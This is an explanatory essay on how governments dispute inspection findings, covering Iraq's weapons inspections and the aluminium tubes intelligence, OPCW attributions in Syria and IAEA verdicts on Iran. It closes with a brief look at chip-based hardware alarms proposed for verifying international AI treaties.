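# Political disputes over international inspection findings, from Iraq and Syria to AI hardware alarms

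## Findings, attributions and verdicts: who decides what

In international inspection, an outside body checks whether a state keeps its promises about weapons or dangerous technology. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks nuclear material, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) checks chemical weapons, and the United Nations twice set up a special commission for Iraq. The experts who inspect, take samples and report form the technical body. Their report goes to a political organ, a body of states such as the UN Security Council, whose members vote on what to do. Governments often quarrel over these reports, and not always about the evidence. Researchers now propose treaties on artificial intelligence (AI) in which some reports would start with monitored computer chips, and governments could quarrel over those too.

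At the Security Council meeting of 14 February 2003, ministers drew very different conclusions from the same report. Hans Blix, who headed the UN inspection commission for Iraq (UNMOVIC), described eleven weeks of inspections. His teams had found no weapons of mass destruction, only a few empty chemical munitions, but an Iraqi document left some 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent "unaccounted for" (Blix, 2003, *Briefing of the Security Council, 14 February 2003*). He told the Council that it should not conclude that the agent existed, but could not rule it out. The United Nations' *Iraq Cooperating with Disarmament Procedures, but Many Banned Weapons Remain Unaccounted For* (2003) summarises the ministers' replies. Dominique de Villepin of France concluded that inspections were producing results and wanted them to continue. Ana Palacio of Spain had listened for evidence of compliance and found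 none. Colin Powell, the US Secretary of State, said that more inspections were not the answer and that the Council had to consider "serious consequences", which everyone in the room understood to mean war.

The ministers did not have to misquote Blix to reach opposing positions. Minutes before he spoke, the analyst Ken Pollack predicted in CNN's *U.N. Inspectors Report to Council* (2003) that a factual report would let the United States argue that Iraq was not complying and let the French and Germans point to some cooperation. Blix reported what his inspectors had seen. The ministers were arguing about whether Iraq had broken its obligations and what should follow, and a list of inspected sites could not settle either question.

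### Four steps

Newspapers and governments tend to conflate four things: findings, attributions, compliance verdicts and responses. The latest Syrian investigation, which the OPCW (2026) published in January, illustrates the differences. The investigators concluded that on 1 October 2016 a cylinder ruptured near a hospital in the town of Kafr Zeita and released chlorine, injuring 35 named people. This is a finding, a statement about what happened or what is present. Their conclusion that a Syrian Arab Air Force helicopter dropped the cylinder is an attribution, a statement of who is responsible. A statement that Syria thereby broke the Chemical Weapons Convention would be a compliance verdict, which the investigators did not give because they have no authority to make "final findings of non-compliance". Sanctions, a prosecution or an air strike would be a response.

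A chemist can do much to settle a finding. Reaching a verdict also requires a rule to judge the facts by. Choosing a response requires a judgment about downsides and risks, and a chemist has no special authority on those.

The amount of judgment needed to move from a finding to an attribution and then to a verdict varies. Attribution was hardly an issue in Iraq, since the government under inspection controlled the sites. When a rule sets a numerical limit, a finding that the limit has been exceeded nearly settles the verdict. The Security Council had prohibited Iraq from having missiles with a range above 150 kilometres. Missile experts concluded unanimously, from Iraq's own data, that the Al Samoud 2 could fly further, and Blix himself told the Council that the missile was therefore prohibited. Cameroon's ambassador accepted that Iraq had not complied and said it was up to the Council to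 decide how to deal with it. The obligation to cooperate "immediately, unconditionally, and actively" had no numerical threshold, so each minister could decide how much cooperation was enough.

### Who takes each step

| | Finding | Attribution | Compliance verdict | Response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Iraq, 2002–2003 | UNMOVIC and the IAEA | Hardly at issue | Security Council | Security Council; the United States also claimed a right to act without it |
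| Nuclear safeguards | IAEA secretariat | Seldom at issue | IAEA Board of Governors | Board (limited measures), then Security Council |
| Chemical attacks in Syria | OPCW Fact-Finding Mission (FFM) | OPCW Investigation and Identification Team (IIT) | OPCW member states | OPCW member states, then the UN |

States can win a verdict at the IAEA or the OPCW and then fail to get any response from the Security Council, because only the Council gives some members a veto. On anything beyond procedure, nine of its fifteen members must vote in favour, and any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can block the decision. The IAEA's 35-member Board decides most questions by a simple majority of those present and voting. The OPCW's Conference, where every member state sits, decides matters of substance by two thirds of those present and voting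 if consensus fails, and its smaller Executive Council needs two thirds of all its members.

The Security Council gave its verdict on Iraq before the inspectors returned. Resolution 1441, adopted unanimously in November 2002, first decided that Iraq "has been and remains in material breach", then sent the inspectors back in for a "final opportunity". The full text is in the United Nations' *Security Council Holds Iraq in ‘Material Breach’ of Disarmament Obligations* (2002). Blix and his IAEA counterpart were to report any interference or failure to comply, and the Council was to convene and "consider the situation". The resolution did not specify what would happen if the Council could not agree, and its members had voted for it without settling who would make the final decision. France welcomed the end of any "automaticity" in the use of force. Russia and China stressed that only the inspectors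 had authority to report violations. The US ambassador said that nothing in the text constrained a member state from enforcing UN resolutions.

The nuclear system looks more orderly on paper. Under Article XII.C of the IAEA's Statute, inspectors report any non-compliance to the Director General, who transmits the report to the Board. The Board calls on the state to remedy any non-compliance "it finds to have occurred" and reports it to the Security Council and the General Assembly. IAEA documents call the Board's decision a finding, but it is a verdict that states vote on. The Statute uses "shall" at each stage, which makes the sequence automatic in theory, as the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Noncompliance Reporting and the Iran Case* observes.

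In practice, the Board has delayed reporting non-compliance. It declared Iran non-compliant on 12 June 2025 by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions, according to UN Geneva (2025), but did not report Iran to the Security Council until 9 September 2026, by 23 votes to 3, with 8 abstentions. The UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), a joint statement with France, Germany and the United States, calls the duty to report "mandatory" but in the same passage describes the Board repeatedly deferring it to give Iran time. The delay may have been lawful, since the Statute sets no deadline and, according to *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance*, the closing steps of Article XII.C can be taken in sequence or all at once, but it was a political choice. A strong response is also unlikely now. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.N. nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the U.N.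 Security Council* (2026), sanctions are not expected because Russia and China, which both voted against the resolution, hold vetoes on the Security Council.

The OPCW separated finding from attribution because states would not at first let it do both. Its Fact-Finding Mission could confirm only whether chemical weapons had been used. A joint body with the UN named attackers until it lost its mandate. The Arms Control Association's *OPCW Investigation Confirms Syria Responsible for Three Chemical Attacks in 2017* recounts that more than two thirds of the OPCW's Conference voted in 2018 to create the Investigation and Identification Team (IIT), to get round Russia's veto in the Security Council. The IIT may identify which air force dropped a bomb, but its first report (OPCW, 2020) left "matters of State compliance" to the member states and the UN. Because the Convention forbids any use of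 chemical weapons, identifying the attacker logically leaves very little to decide about compliance, and the title of Arms Control Law's *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2020) treats the two steps as one. Nearly all of the procedure still remains, however. The OPCW's own penalties are limited, and it refers the gravest cases to the General Assembly and the Security Council. Clingendael Spectator notes that some states found this circular, since deadlock in the Council was the reason for creating the IIT.

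### How much proof, and who owes it

A standard of proof is how strong the evidence must be before a body states a conclusion. The IIT uses "reasonable grounds", which it explains as a sufficient and reliable body of information and describes as the usual standard of international fact-finding bodies. This standard is higher than suspicion, which is enough to justify sending an inspector. With reasonable grounds, a careful person can justifiably believe that something happened, though new evidence might still overturn that belief. Criminal courts require a higher standard before they punish anyone, proof beyond reasonable doubt, which rules out every other sensible explanation of the evidence.

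The label can understate the strength of the findings. In the 2020 report on three attacks at the Syrian town of Ltamenah, the investigators described their conclusions as the only ones they could reasonably reach from all the information taken together, which is not far from the criminal standard. They also thought that such attacks happen only on orders from the top of the armed forces, but they did not name a specific chain of command because they lacked sufficient evidence for one. Critics who object that the OPCW has not proved its case beyond reasonable doubt are correct, but their objection does not identify an error in its work.

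The burden of proof, meaning the duty to supply the evidence, is a separate matter. In Iraq it fell on the inspected state. Blix told the Council that Iraq should hand over the missing agent if it existed, or present credible evidence that it did not; it was "not the task of the inspectors to find it". Eleven weeks without a discovery therefore did not clear Iraq, which made Palacio's reading possible. The rule is harsh on a state that has destroyed its stocks but kept bad records, and Blix conceded that the evidence might not always be easy to produce. In Syria the burden fell in practice on the investigators. They could not compel anyone to give evidence, and the Assad government never let them visit the sites.

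Nuclear safeguards fall somewhere between. Sanaa Alvira, a former fellow in the IAEA's safeguards department, points out in *Compliance Conundrums and the Credibility of the IAEA* that the agency does not have to prove a secret weapons programme. It looks for signs that material may have been diverted, and after a non-compliance verdict the state must restore confidence. Alvira adds that non-compliance has no agreed definition, so people easily mistake the verdict for proof of a bomb programme. The June 2025 verdict on Iran was narrower than that. According to a Reuters report carried by MyJoyOnline, the text condemned Iran's failures since 2019 to cooperate fully over undeclared nuclear material and activities.

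### Pretext and dismissal

A finding is a pretext when a government gives it as the reason for an action it would have taken anyway. Governments worry about this in advance. Syria's foreign minister told the UN Security Council in 2003 that his country had voted for resolution 1441 only after assurances that nobody would use it as a pretext for war. The charge that a finding is being used as a pretext is easy to make but hard to prove. It also has no bearing on whether the finding is true, since an accurate report serves as a pretext at least as well as a false one.

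Dismissal, the opposite failure, is rejecting a finding or an alarm for reasons other than the strength of its evidence. The usual reasons are who raised it, whom it helps, or what people would have to give up if they believed it. Rejecting a false alarm on those grounds is still dismissal, because the person was right only by luck.

Iran's reply to the September 2026 vote shows why the four steps matter. Its ambassador in Vienna, Reza Najafi, called the resolution a "political tool". That is at least arguable as a description of a vote among governments, but it would be a dismissal if applied to the uranium traces that inspectors detected at undeclared sites, because the motives of the states that voted have no bearing on what was in the samples. Najafi also argued that American and Israeli strikes had made safe access for inspectors "materially impossible". That is a substantive claim about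 why Iran was not performing its obligations, and it deserves an answer on its merits.

Many disagreements over findings involve neither failure, because experts can read the same image differently. Powell showed the Council satellite pictures as evidence that Iraq was cleaning up a munitions depot before inspectors arrived. Blix later said, with Powell present, that the two images were taken several weeks apart and that the movement of munitions could just as easily have been routine. He questioned only that piece of evidence and gave an innocent explanation that others could check.

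This suggests that the best single sign to look for in other cases is whether a party says beforehand what evidence would change its mind. De Villepin came close when he said that France did not exclude force if the inspectors reported that they could not continue, and proposed taking stock on 14 March. Powell also described what real cooperation would look like, with documents flooding out of homes and factories and scientists lining up for interviews. But a country with nothing left to hide might have had few documents to produce, and a condition that an innocent party cannot meet is a poor test. It also counts against a party if it withholds access and then complains of gaps in the evidence, or proposes a rival explanation without supporting evidence. The IIT considered the positions of the former Syrian authorities on Kafr Zeita but could obtain no concrete information to support them.

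These signs can mislead. Russia already opposed the war when it gave the inspectors a point-by-point rebuttal of Powell's case just before the February meeting, so the rebuttal may not show that Russia was weighing the evidence. Allies who vote together may be following orders or may have found the same report convincing.

### Alarms from chips

A treaty on AI would probably add machines to the chain. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) explain that chips are the natural thing to watch because large-scale AI needs thousands of specialised processors in big, power-hungry buildings, whereas data and algorithms take up little space and are easier to hide. One tool is attestation, in which a chip produces a signed report on its own state and software that others can check. A hardware alarm is a signal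 from monitored AI hardware that something departs from what the treaty allows or expects, such as a missing attestation or a power reading too high for the declared work. Automatic checks appeal partly because they can return only a yes or no, which keeps a company's models out of foreign hands. Much of this technology does not exist yet or has not faced serious attack, and Baker and colleagues expect that states could get round the chip-based layers until it improves. This is one reason they also want whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence. Even a perfect alarm would only be a finding, and someone would still have to work out who caused it, decide whether it amounted to a breach, and choose a response. The paper's options range from requesting clarification to switching off whole computing clusters during an investigation.

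## "Unaccounted for" and "present": UN inspectors in Iraq

Nobody had seen the 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent that Blix mentioned in February 2003; the figure was calculated from a discrepancy between Iraqi documents. In 1998 an inspector found a record of the bombs Iraq had used in its war with Iran in a safe at Iraqi Air Force headquarters. Iraqi officials took it from her, and Iraq handed it over only after inspections resumed more than four years later. Blix (2003) reported in *The Security Council, 27 January 2003* that the record listed 13,000 chemical bombs dropped between 1983 and 1988, but Iraq had declared 19,500. The missing 6,500 bombs would have held about 1,000 tonnes of agent. Either Iraq still had thousands more bombs after the war than it admitted, or one of the two documents was wrong.

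### The material balance

UN inspectors reached most of their figures by a similar method, which the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), at work in Iraq from 1991 to 1998, called a material balance. UNSCOM added up everything Iraq had made or imported, then subtracted everything it had used, lost or destroyed. The remainder was "unaccounted for". The fullest example is UNSCOM's *Letter dated 27 January 1999 from the Permanent Representatives of the Netherlands* (1999), which despite its title is the commission's final accounting, nearly 280 pages long. A remainder can mean hidden weapons, weapons whose use, loss or destruction nobody recorded, or errors in the records, and the calculation cannot show which.

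The method worked best for the 819 long-range missiles Iraq had imported, because the foreign supplier gave UNSCOM its delivery data and the engines' serial numbers.

| What happened to the missiles | Number | Main evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Used before 1980, for example in training | 8 | Iraqi documents |
| Fired in the war with Iran, 1980–1988 | 516 | Iraqi documents, partly corroborated |
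| Used in tests, 1985–1990 | 69 | Iraqi documents, partly corroborated |
| Fired in the Gulf War, 1991 | 93 | Iraqi documents, nearly all corroborated |
| Destroyed in front of inspectors, July 1991 | 48 | UNSCOM's own observation |
| Destroyed in secret, July and October 1991 | 85 | Iraqi documents and the remains of 83 engines |

By November 1997 UNSCOM's members were satisfied that they could account for 817 of the 819.

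Iraq's chemical weapons were less fully accounted for. UNSCOM's *Status of the Verification of Iraq's Chemical Weapons Programme* starts with the 127,941 filled and empty munitions that Iraq said it had in January 1991. Inspectors accounted for nearly all of the 56,281 that had survived the Gulf War, and attributed a discrepancy of several hundred to the difficulty of counting large piles of weapons. They had more trouble accounting for the 41,998 that Iraq said had been lost in the war, including 550 mustard gas shells that were never found, and the 29,662 that Iraq said it had destroyed on its own. Inspectors supervised the destruction of 411 of the 412.5 tonnes of agent stored in bulk. Iraq said it had poured the other 1.5 tonnes, all of it VX nerve agent, onto the ground. Samples from the dump sites contained a breakdown product of VX and a chemical used to stabilise it, which supported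 Iraq's account of where the VX went but did not show how much was dumped there.

These counts also started from Iraq's own totals, so the Air Force record seriously undermined them. If Iraq had dropped fewer bombs on Iran than it said, then the figure for bombs left in 1991 was wrong too, and UNSCOM had been working from an incorrect starting number. UNSCOM did not attempt a balance for biological weapons because it had no firm number for either side of the calculation.

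### The secret destruction of 1991

Resolution 687, the Security Council's cease-fire terms of April 1991, required Iraq to declare its banned weapons and let inspectors supervise their destruction. Iraq declared 48 operational missiles but held back 85 others and all its biological weapons. In March 1992 it admitted having held weapons back and said it had since destroyed them in secret, mostly in the summer of 1991. Iraq later said it had wanted to get rid of items that would "complicate matters and prolong the process", according to UNMOVIC's *Unresolved Disarmament Issues* (2003), but destroying them in secret had the opposite effect. An UNSCOM text hosted by the Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2008) quotes Iraq as telling the Security Council in 1997 that the destruction was "entirely unrecorded", because nobody had foreseen having to prove it.

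UNSCOM therefore had to dig. When it searched for missile engine parts, Iraq gave a series of explanations, each possible but harder to check than the one before. Iraq first said it had blown the parts up and buried them in the desert. Inspectors excavated the sites and found far fewer than were listed. Iraq then said it had dug most of the missing parts up again and melted them in foundries, and it presented 91 ingots weighing 89 tonnes. Only 24 of the ingots showed traces of engine parts, and the same foundries had been melting other things at the time. When the weights still fell short, Iraq said it had thrown the rest into rivers. Inspectors searched the rivers in 1998 and recovered 300 to 400 kilograms of the declared two tonnes.

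Some of Iraq's statements were false. Iraq took inspectors to the site where it said it had destroyed missile launchers in July 1991, but UNSCOM found no sign of destruction in aerial photographs of the site from that month. In August 1997 Iraq changed the date to October 1991. UNSCOM did identify the remains of all ten imported combat launchers, so this lie was about when Iraq had destroyed them. It was good evidence that Iraq had kept launchers for months after promising to give them up, but much weaker evidence that it still had any.

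UNSCOM had reason to be more suspicious of such lies, because it had once been too trusting. *'Good overall picture' provided of military weapons capabilities* records that in June 1995 UNSCOM reported having a good overall picture of the missile and chemical programmes, and said the remaining uncertainties did not fit a pattern of concealment. Two months later Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former head of Iraq's military industry, defected to Jordan. Iraq then handed over boxes of documents from Kamel's chicken farm and admitted that it had put biological agents into weapons. UNSCOM concluded that Iraq had "very substantially misled" it for four years. It withdrew its earlier favourable conclusions, most of which had taken Iraq's declarations at face value, and from then on it wanted documents or physical remains as evidence.

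### Who had to close the gap

In August 1998 Iraq demanded that UNSCOM either show that Iraq still had banned items or declare it disarmed. UNSCOM refused. Resolution 687 required Iraq to disclose and the inspectors to verify. UNSCOM argued that reversing those duties would risk serious error because Iraq controlled the most important information. Resolution 1441 kept the same arrangement in 2002 and required a "currently accurate, full and complete declaration" from Iraq.

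Putting the burden of proof on Iraq was sensible because Iraq knew who had carried out the destruction and where, had accepted the terms at the end of a war it had started by invading Kuwait, and had already been caught lying. But a burden of proof only determines who loses when the evidence runs out. A taxpayer without receipts loses the deduction, and the tax office still does not know whether the money was spent. Similarly, the Council could hold that Iraq had failed to prove its disarmament without knowing whether Iraq had any weapons. Blix kept these questions separate when Iraqi officials asked for the presumption of innocence, replying that UNMOVIC presumed neither that banned items existed nor that they did not.

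UNSCOM's inspectors left in December 1998, just before American and British bombing, and Iraq had no inspectors for almost four years. In 1999 a UN panel of experts concluded that "the bulk" of the banned programmes was gone but that important issues remained, according to the Arms Control Association. UNMOVIC inherited the unresolved questions and sorted about 100 of them into 29 clusters. For each cluster it listed what Iraq could do to resolve it, partly to protect Iraq from later changes to the requirements. The years after 1998 were harder to assess. Iraq declared no banned activity for that period, so UNMOVIC had no declared quantities to compare with what it could account for and had to verify an absence.

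### Blix's three briefings

The briefing of 27 January 2003 was the harshest. Iraq had submitted a declaration of some 12,000 pages, and Blix said most of it reprinted older papers and seemed to contain no new evidence on the open questions. The reprint omitted a page listing imports of about 650 kilograms of growth media, the nutrients used to cultivate bacteria, which was enough for some 5,000 litres of concentrated anthrax. Blix thought the omission looked deliberate because someone had renumbered the pages around the gap. Inspectors had also found empty chemical rocket warheads in a fairly new bunker. Iraq said it had overlooked them since 1991. Blix allowed that this could be true, but said they could also be "the tip of a submerged iceberg", since several thousand chemical rockets were unaccounted for.

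By 14 February the inspectors had made more than 400 visits to more than 300 sites. They never gave notice, almost always got in promptly, and saw no convincing sign that Iraq had known they were coming. The results from their chemical and biological samples were consistent with Iraq's declarations. Blix also reported a new kind of help from Iraq, a list of 83 people who had helped secretly destroy chemical weapons in 1991 and whom inspectors could now interview. The count of empty warheads had begun at 12, and UNMOVIC's *Twelfth Quarterly Report of the United Nations Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission* (2003) added six at another depot, four found by an Iraqi commission of inquiry and two by inspectors.

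Iraq itself had declared the clearest violation. Its Al Samoud 2 missile had flown up to 183 kilometres in tests, over the limit of 150, and after the experts' ruling UNMOVIC ordered Iraq to destroy the missiles. Iraq began on 1 March. Six days later Blix (2003), in *Oral introduction of the 12th quarterly report of UNMOVIC*, told the Council that 34 had been destroyed. "We are not watching the breaking of toothpicks," he said. He reported that Iraq was also digging up a disposal site once thought too dangerous to investigate fully, and had unearthed eight complete bombs, two still full of liquid. At best, the excavation might establish how many bombs Iraq had destroyed there, but the number it had made would still need to be established.

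Blix thought that the remaining tasks would take "not years, nor weeks, but months", even with a cooperative Iraq. The Iraq Inquiry, the British government's official investigation of the war, records that a draft resolution before the Council gave Iraq until 17 March. Inspections ended that day, the UN withdrew its staff the next, and the invasion began on 19 March. In June, Blix reported in *Notes for the briefing of the Security Council* (2003) that before the invasion Iraq had destroyed 50 of the 75 Al Samoud 2 missiles it had declared deployed.

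### From a gap to a hidden stock

Many governments went from "unaccounted for" to "hidden". Laid out in order, their reasoning needed five premises:

1. Iraq had possessed weapons that it could not account for.
2. If Iraq had destroyed them, it could have proved it.
3. A government with nothing to hide would have given that proof.
4. Weapons that Iraq had kept, or made since, would still be usable.
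5. Inspectors could have missed them.

The best-supported claim was that Iraq's accounts had large gaps. The 1,000 tonnes of agent amounted to about a quarter of the 3,859 tonnes that Iraq said it had ever produced. But Iraq's innocent explanations were often plausible. Its figures for the ingredients of chemical agents differed by more than 1,700 tonnes, which it blamed on poor delivery records, spillage and leakage. A country that had fought an eight-year war and then been heavily bombed could easily have had such discrepancies.

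The argument that proof must exist rested partly on Iraq's bureaucracy. Blix pointed out that Iraq had budgets, letters of credit and production reports like any other large administration. It had also repeatedly said that no more documents existed, then produced some. In January 2003 inspectors found about 3,000 pages, many of them on enriching uranium with lasers, in a scientist's home. When Iraq named the people who had destroyed its weapons, Blix reasoned that a government that could name them must also have records of the quantities. This inference was fair for papers in general but weaker for an operation meant to leave no trace. Even honest digging could not determine how much liquid had been poured into the soil twelve years earlier.

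Iraq's reluctance to cooperate probably did the most to persuade people that it had hidden weapons. Sanctions had been crippling the country for over a decade and an army was assembling on its border, so it had every reason to open its files if they would clear it. South Africa had done so after giving up its nuclear weapons, and Blix held it up as the model. The Acronym Institute reproduces a list of questions from January 2003 in which each gap in Iraq's account is treated as an accusation, including the lack of evidence of what had happened to 26,000 litres of anthrax and 550 mustard shells. But reluctance is evidence of hidden weapons only to the extent that a disarmed Iraq would have cooperated more. Blix himself suggested that scientists who refused to be interviewed without an official present might have wanted a witness that they had said nothing forbidden, which is a sensible precaution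 in a dictatorship whether or not there is anything to hide.

When UNSCOM tested some recovered mustard shells in 1998, the agent was still 94 to 97 per cent pure after seven years, although Iraq had argued that the missing shells no longer mattered because their contents would have degraded. Less stable agents might have degraded more. Writing in openDemocracy after the invasion, one analyst thought that any stocks from before 1991 would almost certainly have decomposed. Iraq might also have made new weapons. It had once built a biological weapons plant and made more than 27,000 litres of agent within two years, and it had now gone almost four years without inspectors.

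The remaining premise is that inspectors could have missed the weapons. It had a strong precedent, since Iraq had disguised that same plant as a civilian one and shown it to inspectors from 1991 to 1995. It also made the argument almost impossible to refute by inspection, because anyone who held it firmly enough could discount each site where inspectors found nothing.

### What an empty-handed search shows

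A hypothetical example shows how much an unsuccessful search should change an observer's mind. Suppose the observer thinks it 90 per cent likely that Iraq has stocks. Of 100 countries that look to this observer exactly like Iraq, 90 would have stocks and 10 would not. If inspectors have a 50 per cent chance of finding stocks where they exist, and never report stocks that are not there, they will find them in 45 countries and find nothing in the other 55. Of those 55 countries, 45 have stocks, so an observer who hears that the inspectors found nothing should lower the probability to 45 out of 55, or about 82 per cent. If the chance of finding stocks is 90 per cent, inspectors will miss them in only 9 countries. They will then find nothing in 19 countries, those 9 and the 10 without stocks, so the probability falls to 9 out of 19, or about 47 per cent.

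In general, if *p* is the probability before the search and *d* is the chance that the search would find stocks if they existed, the probability after finding nothing is

*p*(1 − *d*) / [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)]

The table applies this to three observers.

| Belief before the search | If *d* is 10% | If *d* is 50% | If *d* is 90% | If *d* is 99% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 47% | 33% | 9% | 1% |
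| 90% | 89% | 82% | 47% | 8% |
| 99% | 99% | 98% | 91% | 50% |

Starting beliefs matter, and an observer who begins at 99 per cent is hard to persuade otherwise. But people who started with the same belief could still reasonably draw very different conclusions from Blix's report, because they disagreed about *d*. In the Council debate of 7 March, summarised by the United Nations (2003), Iraq's representative said that the inspectors had proved there were no weapons, which is true only if *d* is 100 per cent. The British foreign secretary, Jack Straw, held that inspections could not achieve complete disarmament without Iraq's full and active help. Although nobody in the chamber gave a figure for *d*, most of the quarrel over whether inspections were "working" was about its value.

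The evidence was mixed on how likely inspectors were to find anything Iraq had hidden. They could go anywhere without warning, had helicopters, surveillance aircraft and ground-penetrating radar, and visited 44 sites that no inspector had seen before. In some cases, governments' intelligence led them to places where they found nothing banned. But there were only about 100 inspectors, and Blix admitted that they did not know "every cave and corner". UNMOVIC warned that inspectors might have missed the entrance to an underground facility, and that a laboratory on trucks would be easy to dismantle and hard to pick out among many thousands of similar vehicles.

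The number of visits did not settle the question either, because the inspections were not independent. If they had been, and each had a half per cent chance of finding the stocks, 400 of them would together have had a chance of about 87 per cent. But all 400 could fail for the same reason if nobody knew where to look or if the weapons were moved around. This is why Blix told the Council that he would rather have twice as much good information about sites than twice as many inspectors. The information was getting worse. According to the Iraq Inquiry, by late February the British were "less confident" about the sites they were suggesting than about earlier ones.

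The figure also depends on what the inspectors were looking for. Hiding 6,500 bombs takes storage, transport and many people who know about it, while a few containers of anthrax would fit in a garage. That winter's searches were therefore much better evidence against a large chemical stockpile than against a small biological one. People who spoke of "weapons of mass destruction" as a single thing lost that distinction.

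When Blix asked for months of further inspections, he was in effect asking to raise *d*, the chance of detection. He wanted private interviews outside Iraq, checks on road traffic and more excavation. If these had raised *d* from 50 to 90 per cent, a further failure to find anything would have lowered the observer's estimate in the example from 82 per cent to 47. Those who thought Iraq could defeat any inspection saw little point in waiting, because they expected *d* to stay low however long the inspectors had.

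### What the Iraq Survey Group found

After the invasion, the United States set up the Iraq Survey Group, a team of about 1,600 people that included British and Australian members, to look for the weapons. *Finding the Truth* describes its work and is by Charles Duelfer, a former deputy head of UNSCOM who led the group from January 2004. Military and intelligence agencies had listed more than 500 suspect sites before the war. Teams visited many of them, some already looted, and found no stockpiles. Tips about hidden weapons were almost never useful, and many were attempts to collect a reward. The group learned most from interviewing hundreds of Iraqis, including Saddam Hussein, who talked to an FBI agent for several hours a day over several months.

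The main conclusion of the Iraq Survey Group's *Comprehensive Report of the Special Advisor to the DCI on Iraq's WMD* (2004) was that Iraq's ability to make such weapons was essentially destroyed in 1991. In the chemical volume, the group judged that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile that year, as Iraq had said since 1992, and found no credible sign that production had resumed. A small number of old, abandoned munitions did turn up. RFE/RL reported that Duelfer told the US Senate he could not yet say definitively whether any material had left Iraq before the war, or answer every question about retained stocks, but that he judged there were none. According to the Iraq Inquiry, a 2005 addendum predicted that a few more degraded munitions would surface but would pose no significant military threat.

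The assumption about how an innocent government behaves was therefore the most mistaken. The Survey Group concluded, in findings that the Iraq Inquiry quotes, that Saddam wanted to end sanctions while preserving the ability to rebuild his weapons afterward. Full disclosure would have helped end sanctions but made rebuilding harder, because it would have exposed the people, equipment and suppliers he would need again. He also had reason to value a reputation for being armed. Senior Iraqis credited chemical weapons and missiles with forcing Iran to end the war in 1988, and Duelfer reports that they also thought such weapons had helped dissuade the United States from removing the regime in 1991. If Saddam believed this, he might well have wanted to convince the Security Council that he had disarmed while keeping neighboring Iran unsure, which would have been difficult to do at the same time.

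Iraq was still not in compliance. The Survey Group found activities and materials that Iraq should have declared to the inspectors, and its first head, David Kay, reported a clandestine network of laboratories with equipment suitable for chemical and biological weapons research, according to the Acronym Institute. Governments that said in 2003 that Iraq was failing to meet its obligations were right, but some wrongly took the failure as proof of a stockpile.

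## Government intelligence against inspectors' evidence before the Iraq war

Besides pointing to gaps in Iraq's accounts, the American and British governments said they had direct evidence of new weapons work from defectors, intercepted conversations, satellites and friendly intelligence services. They could not show most of it without exposing their sources. Inspectors, by contrast, could report only evidence they had checked themselves and could show in public, Blix (2003) said in his *Briefing of the Security Council* of 14 February.

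A government can therefore know something that inspectors are unable to confirm, or believe something false that nobody outside its agencies has a chance to correct. An outsider cannot easily tell which is happening unless the claim concerns an object, document or place that inspectors can examine themselves, as several of the claims about Iraq did.

Colin Powell's presentation to the Security Council on 5 February 2003 was the fullest public version of the American case. Most of it came from the National Intelligence Estimate of October 2002, which US intelligence agencies had jointly written in about three weeks. Powell was wary of the material and spent several days going through the draft with CIA analysts. His own department's intelligence bureau listed 38 items in it as weak or unsubstantiated, and drafters removed or changed 28 of them, according to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's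 *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004). An early CIA draft claimed that Iraq's specifications for some aluminium tubes were so exact that a tube would count as defective if Powell rolled it under his hand. Powell left out this claim, which government engineers told the committee was false. But two days before the speech, the bureau was still complaining that the draft presented informants' reports as fact, with phrases such as "we know that".

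### The aluminium tubes

A gas centrifuge enriches uranium by spinning it as a gas inside a strong, thin-walled cylinder called a rotor. According to The New York Times, US agencies learned in early 2001 that Iraq planned to buy 60,000 high-strength aluminium tubes from Hong Kong. Until then they had agreed that Iraq wanted nuclear weapons but had not restarted its programme. The CIA now decided that the tubes were probably for centrifuge rotors, and in the October 2002 intelligence estimate most agencies called them "compelling evidence" of a revived programme. The Energy Department, which has most of the government's nuclear expertise, thought they were more likely to be casings for artillery rockets. The State Department's intelligence bureau agreed, as did the IAEA, which had reached that view by July 2001. Officials who cited the tubes in public played down these dissents, according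 to the Arms Control Association's *Iraq Intelligence Failures*.

*Case Study*, the Iraq chapter of the 2005 report by the presidential WMD Commission under Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb, describes the dispute over the tubes in detail. The commissioners considered it largely a technical question whose critical facts were "known or knowable". The tubes exactly matched those in an Iraqi rocket, the Nasser 81, which Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. The CIA relied for its view of rockets on the National Ground Intelligence Center, the US Army's experts on conventional weapons. The center's two main rocket analysts did not know the Nasser's dimensions, which the Energy Department had published in August 2001. A CIA officer suggested tracking down the specifications of the Italian rocket that Iraq had copied. The agency refused in September 2002, saying it had already judged the tubes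 to be for centrifuges.

| Feature of the tubes | Why the CIA and its allies thought of centrifuges | Contrary evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alloy | It suggested a nuclear use | Fourteen other countries had used it in rockets, and so had Iraq |
| Wall thickness | Too thick for a rocket | The same as in the Nasser 81 |
| Tolerances (the error allowed in each dimension) | Too strict for a rocket | Inexperienced engineers often set them too strictly when copying equipment |
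| Price | Up to $17.50 each, which implied a high priority | An American manufacturer quoted $19.27, without the strict tolerances |
| Iraq's statement that they were for rockets | A cover story | Iraq's own design and purchase records, which the IAEA examined |

It was harder to settle whether the tubes would have worked in centrifuges. All the agencies agreed that they could, and the CIA stressed this agreement when it briefed senior officials. But the tubes could have worked in centrifuges even if Iraq wanted them for rockets, so the agreement was nearly worthless as evidence of Iraq's intentions. How well they would have worked mattered more. Oak Ridge National Laboratory found that they would have made poor rotors, and Iraq would have needed 10,000 to 14,000 such centrifuges to make enough uranium for one bomb a year. In January 2003 CIA contractors spun some tubes to see whether they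 would survive at high speed. The initial results suggested that they would not. The contractors then issued a correction, which the Energy Department did not believe. A former senior official said the tests had inflamed the dispute.

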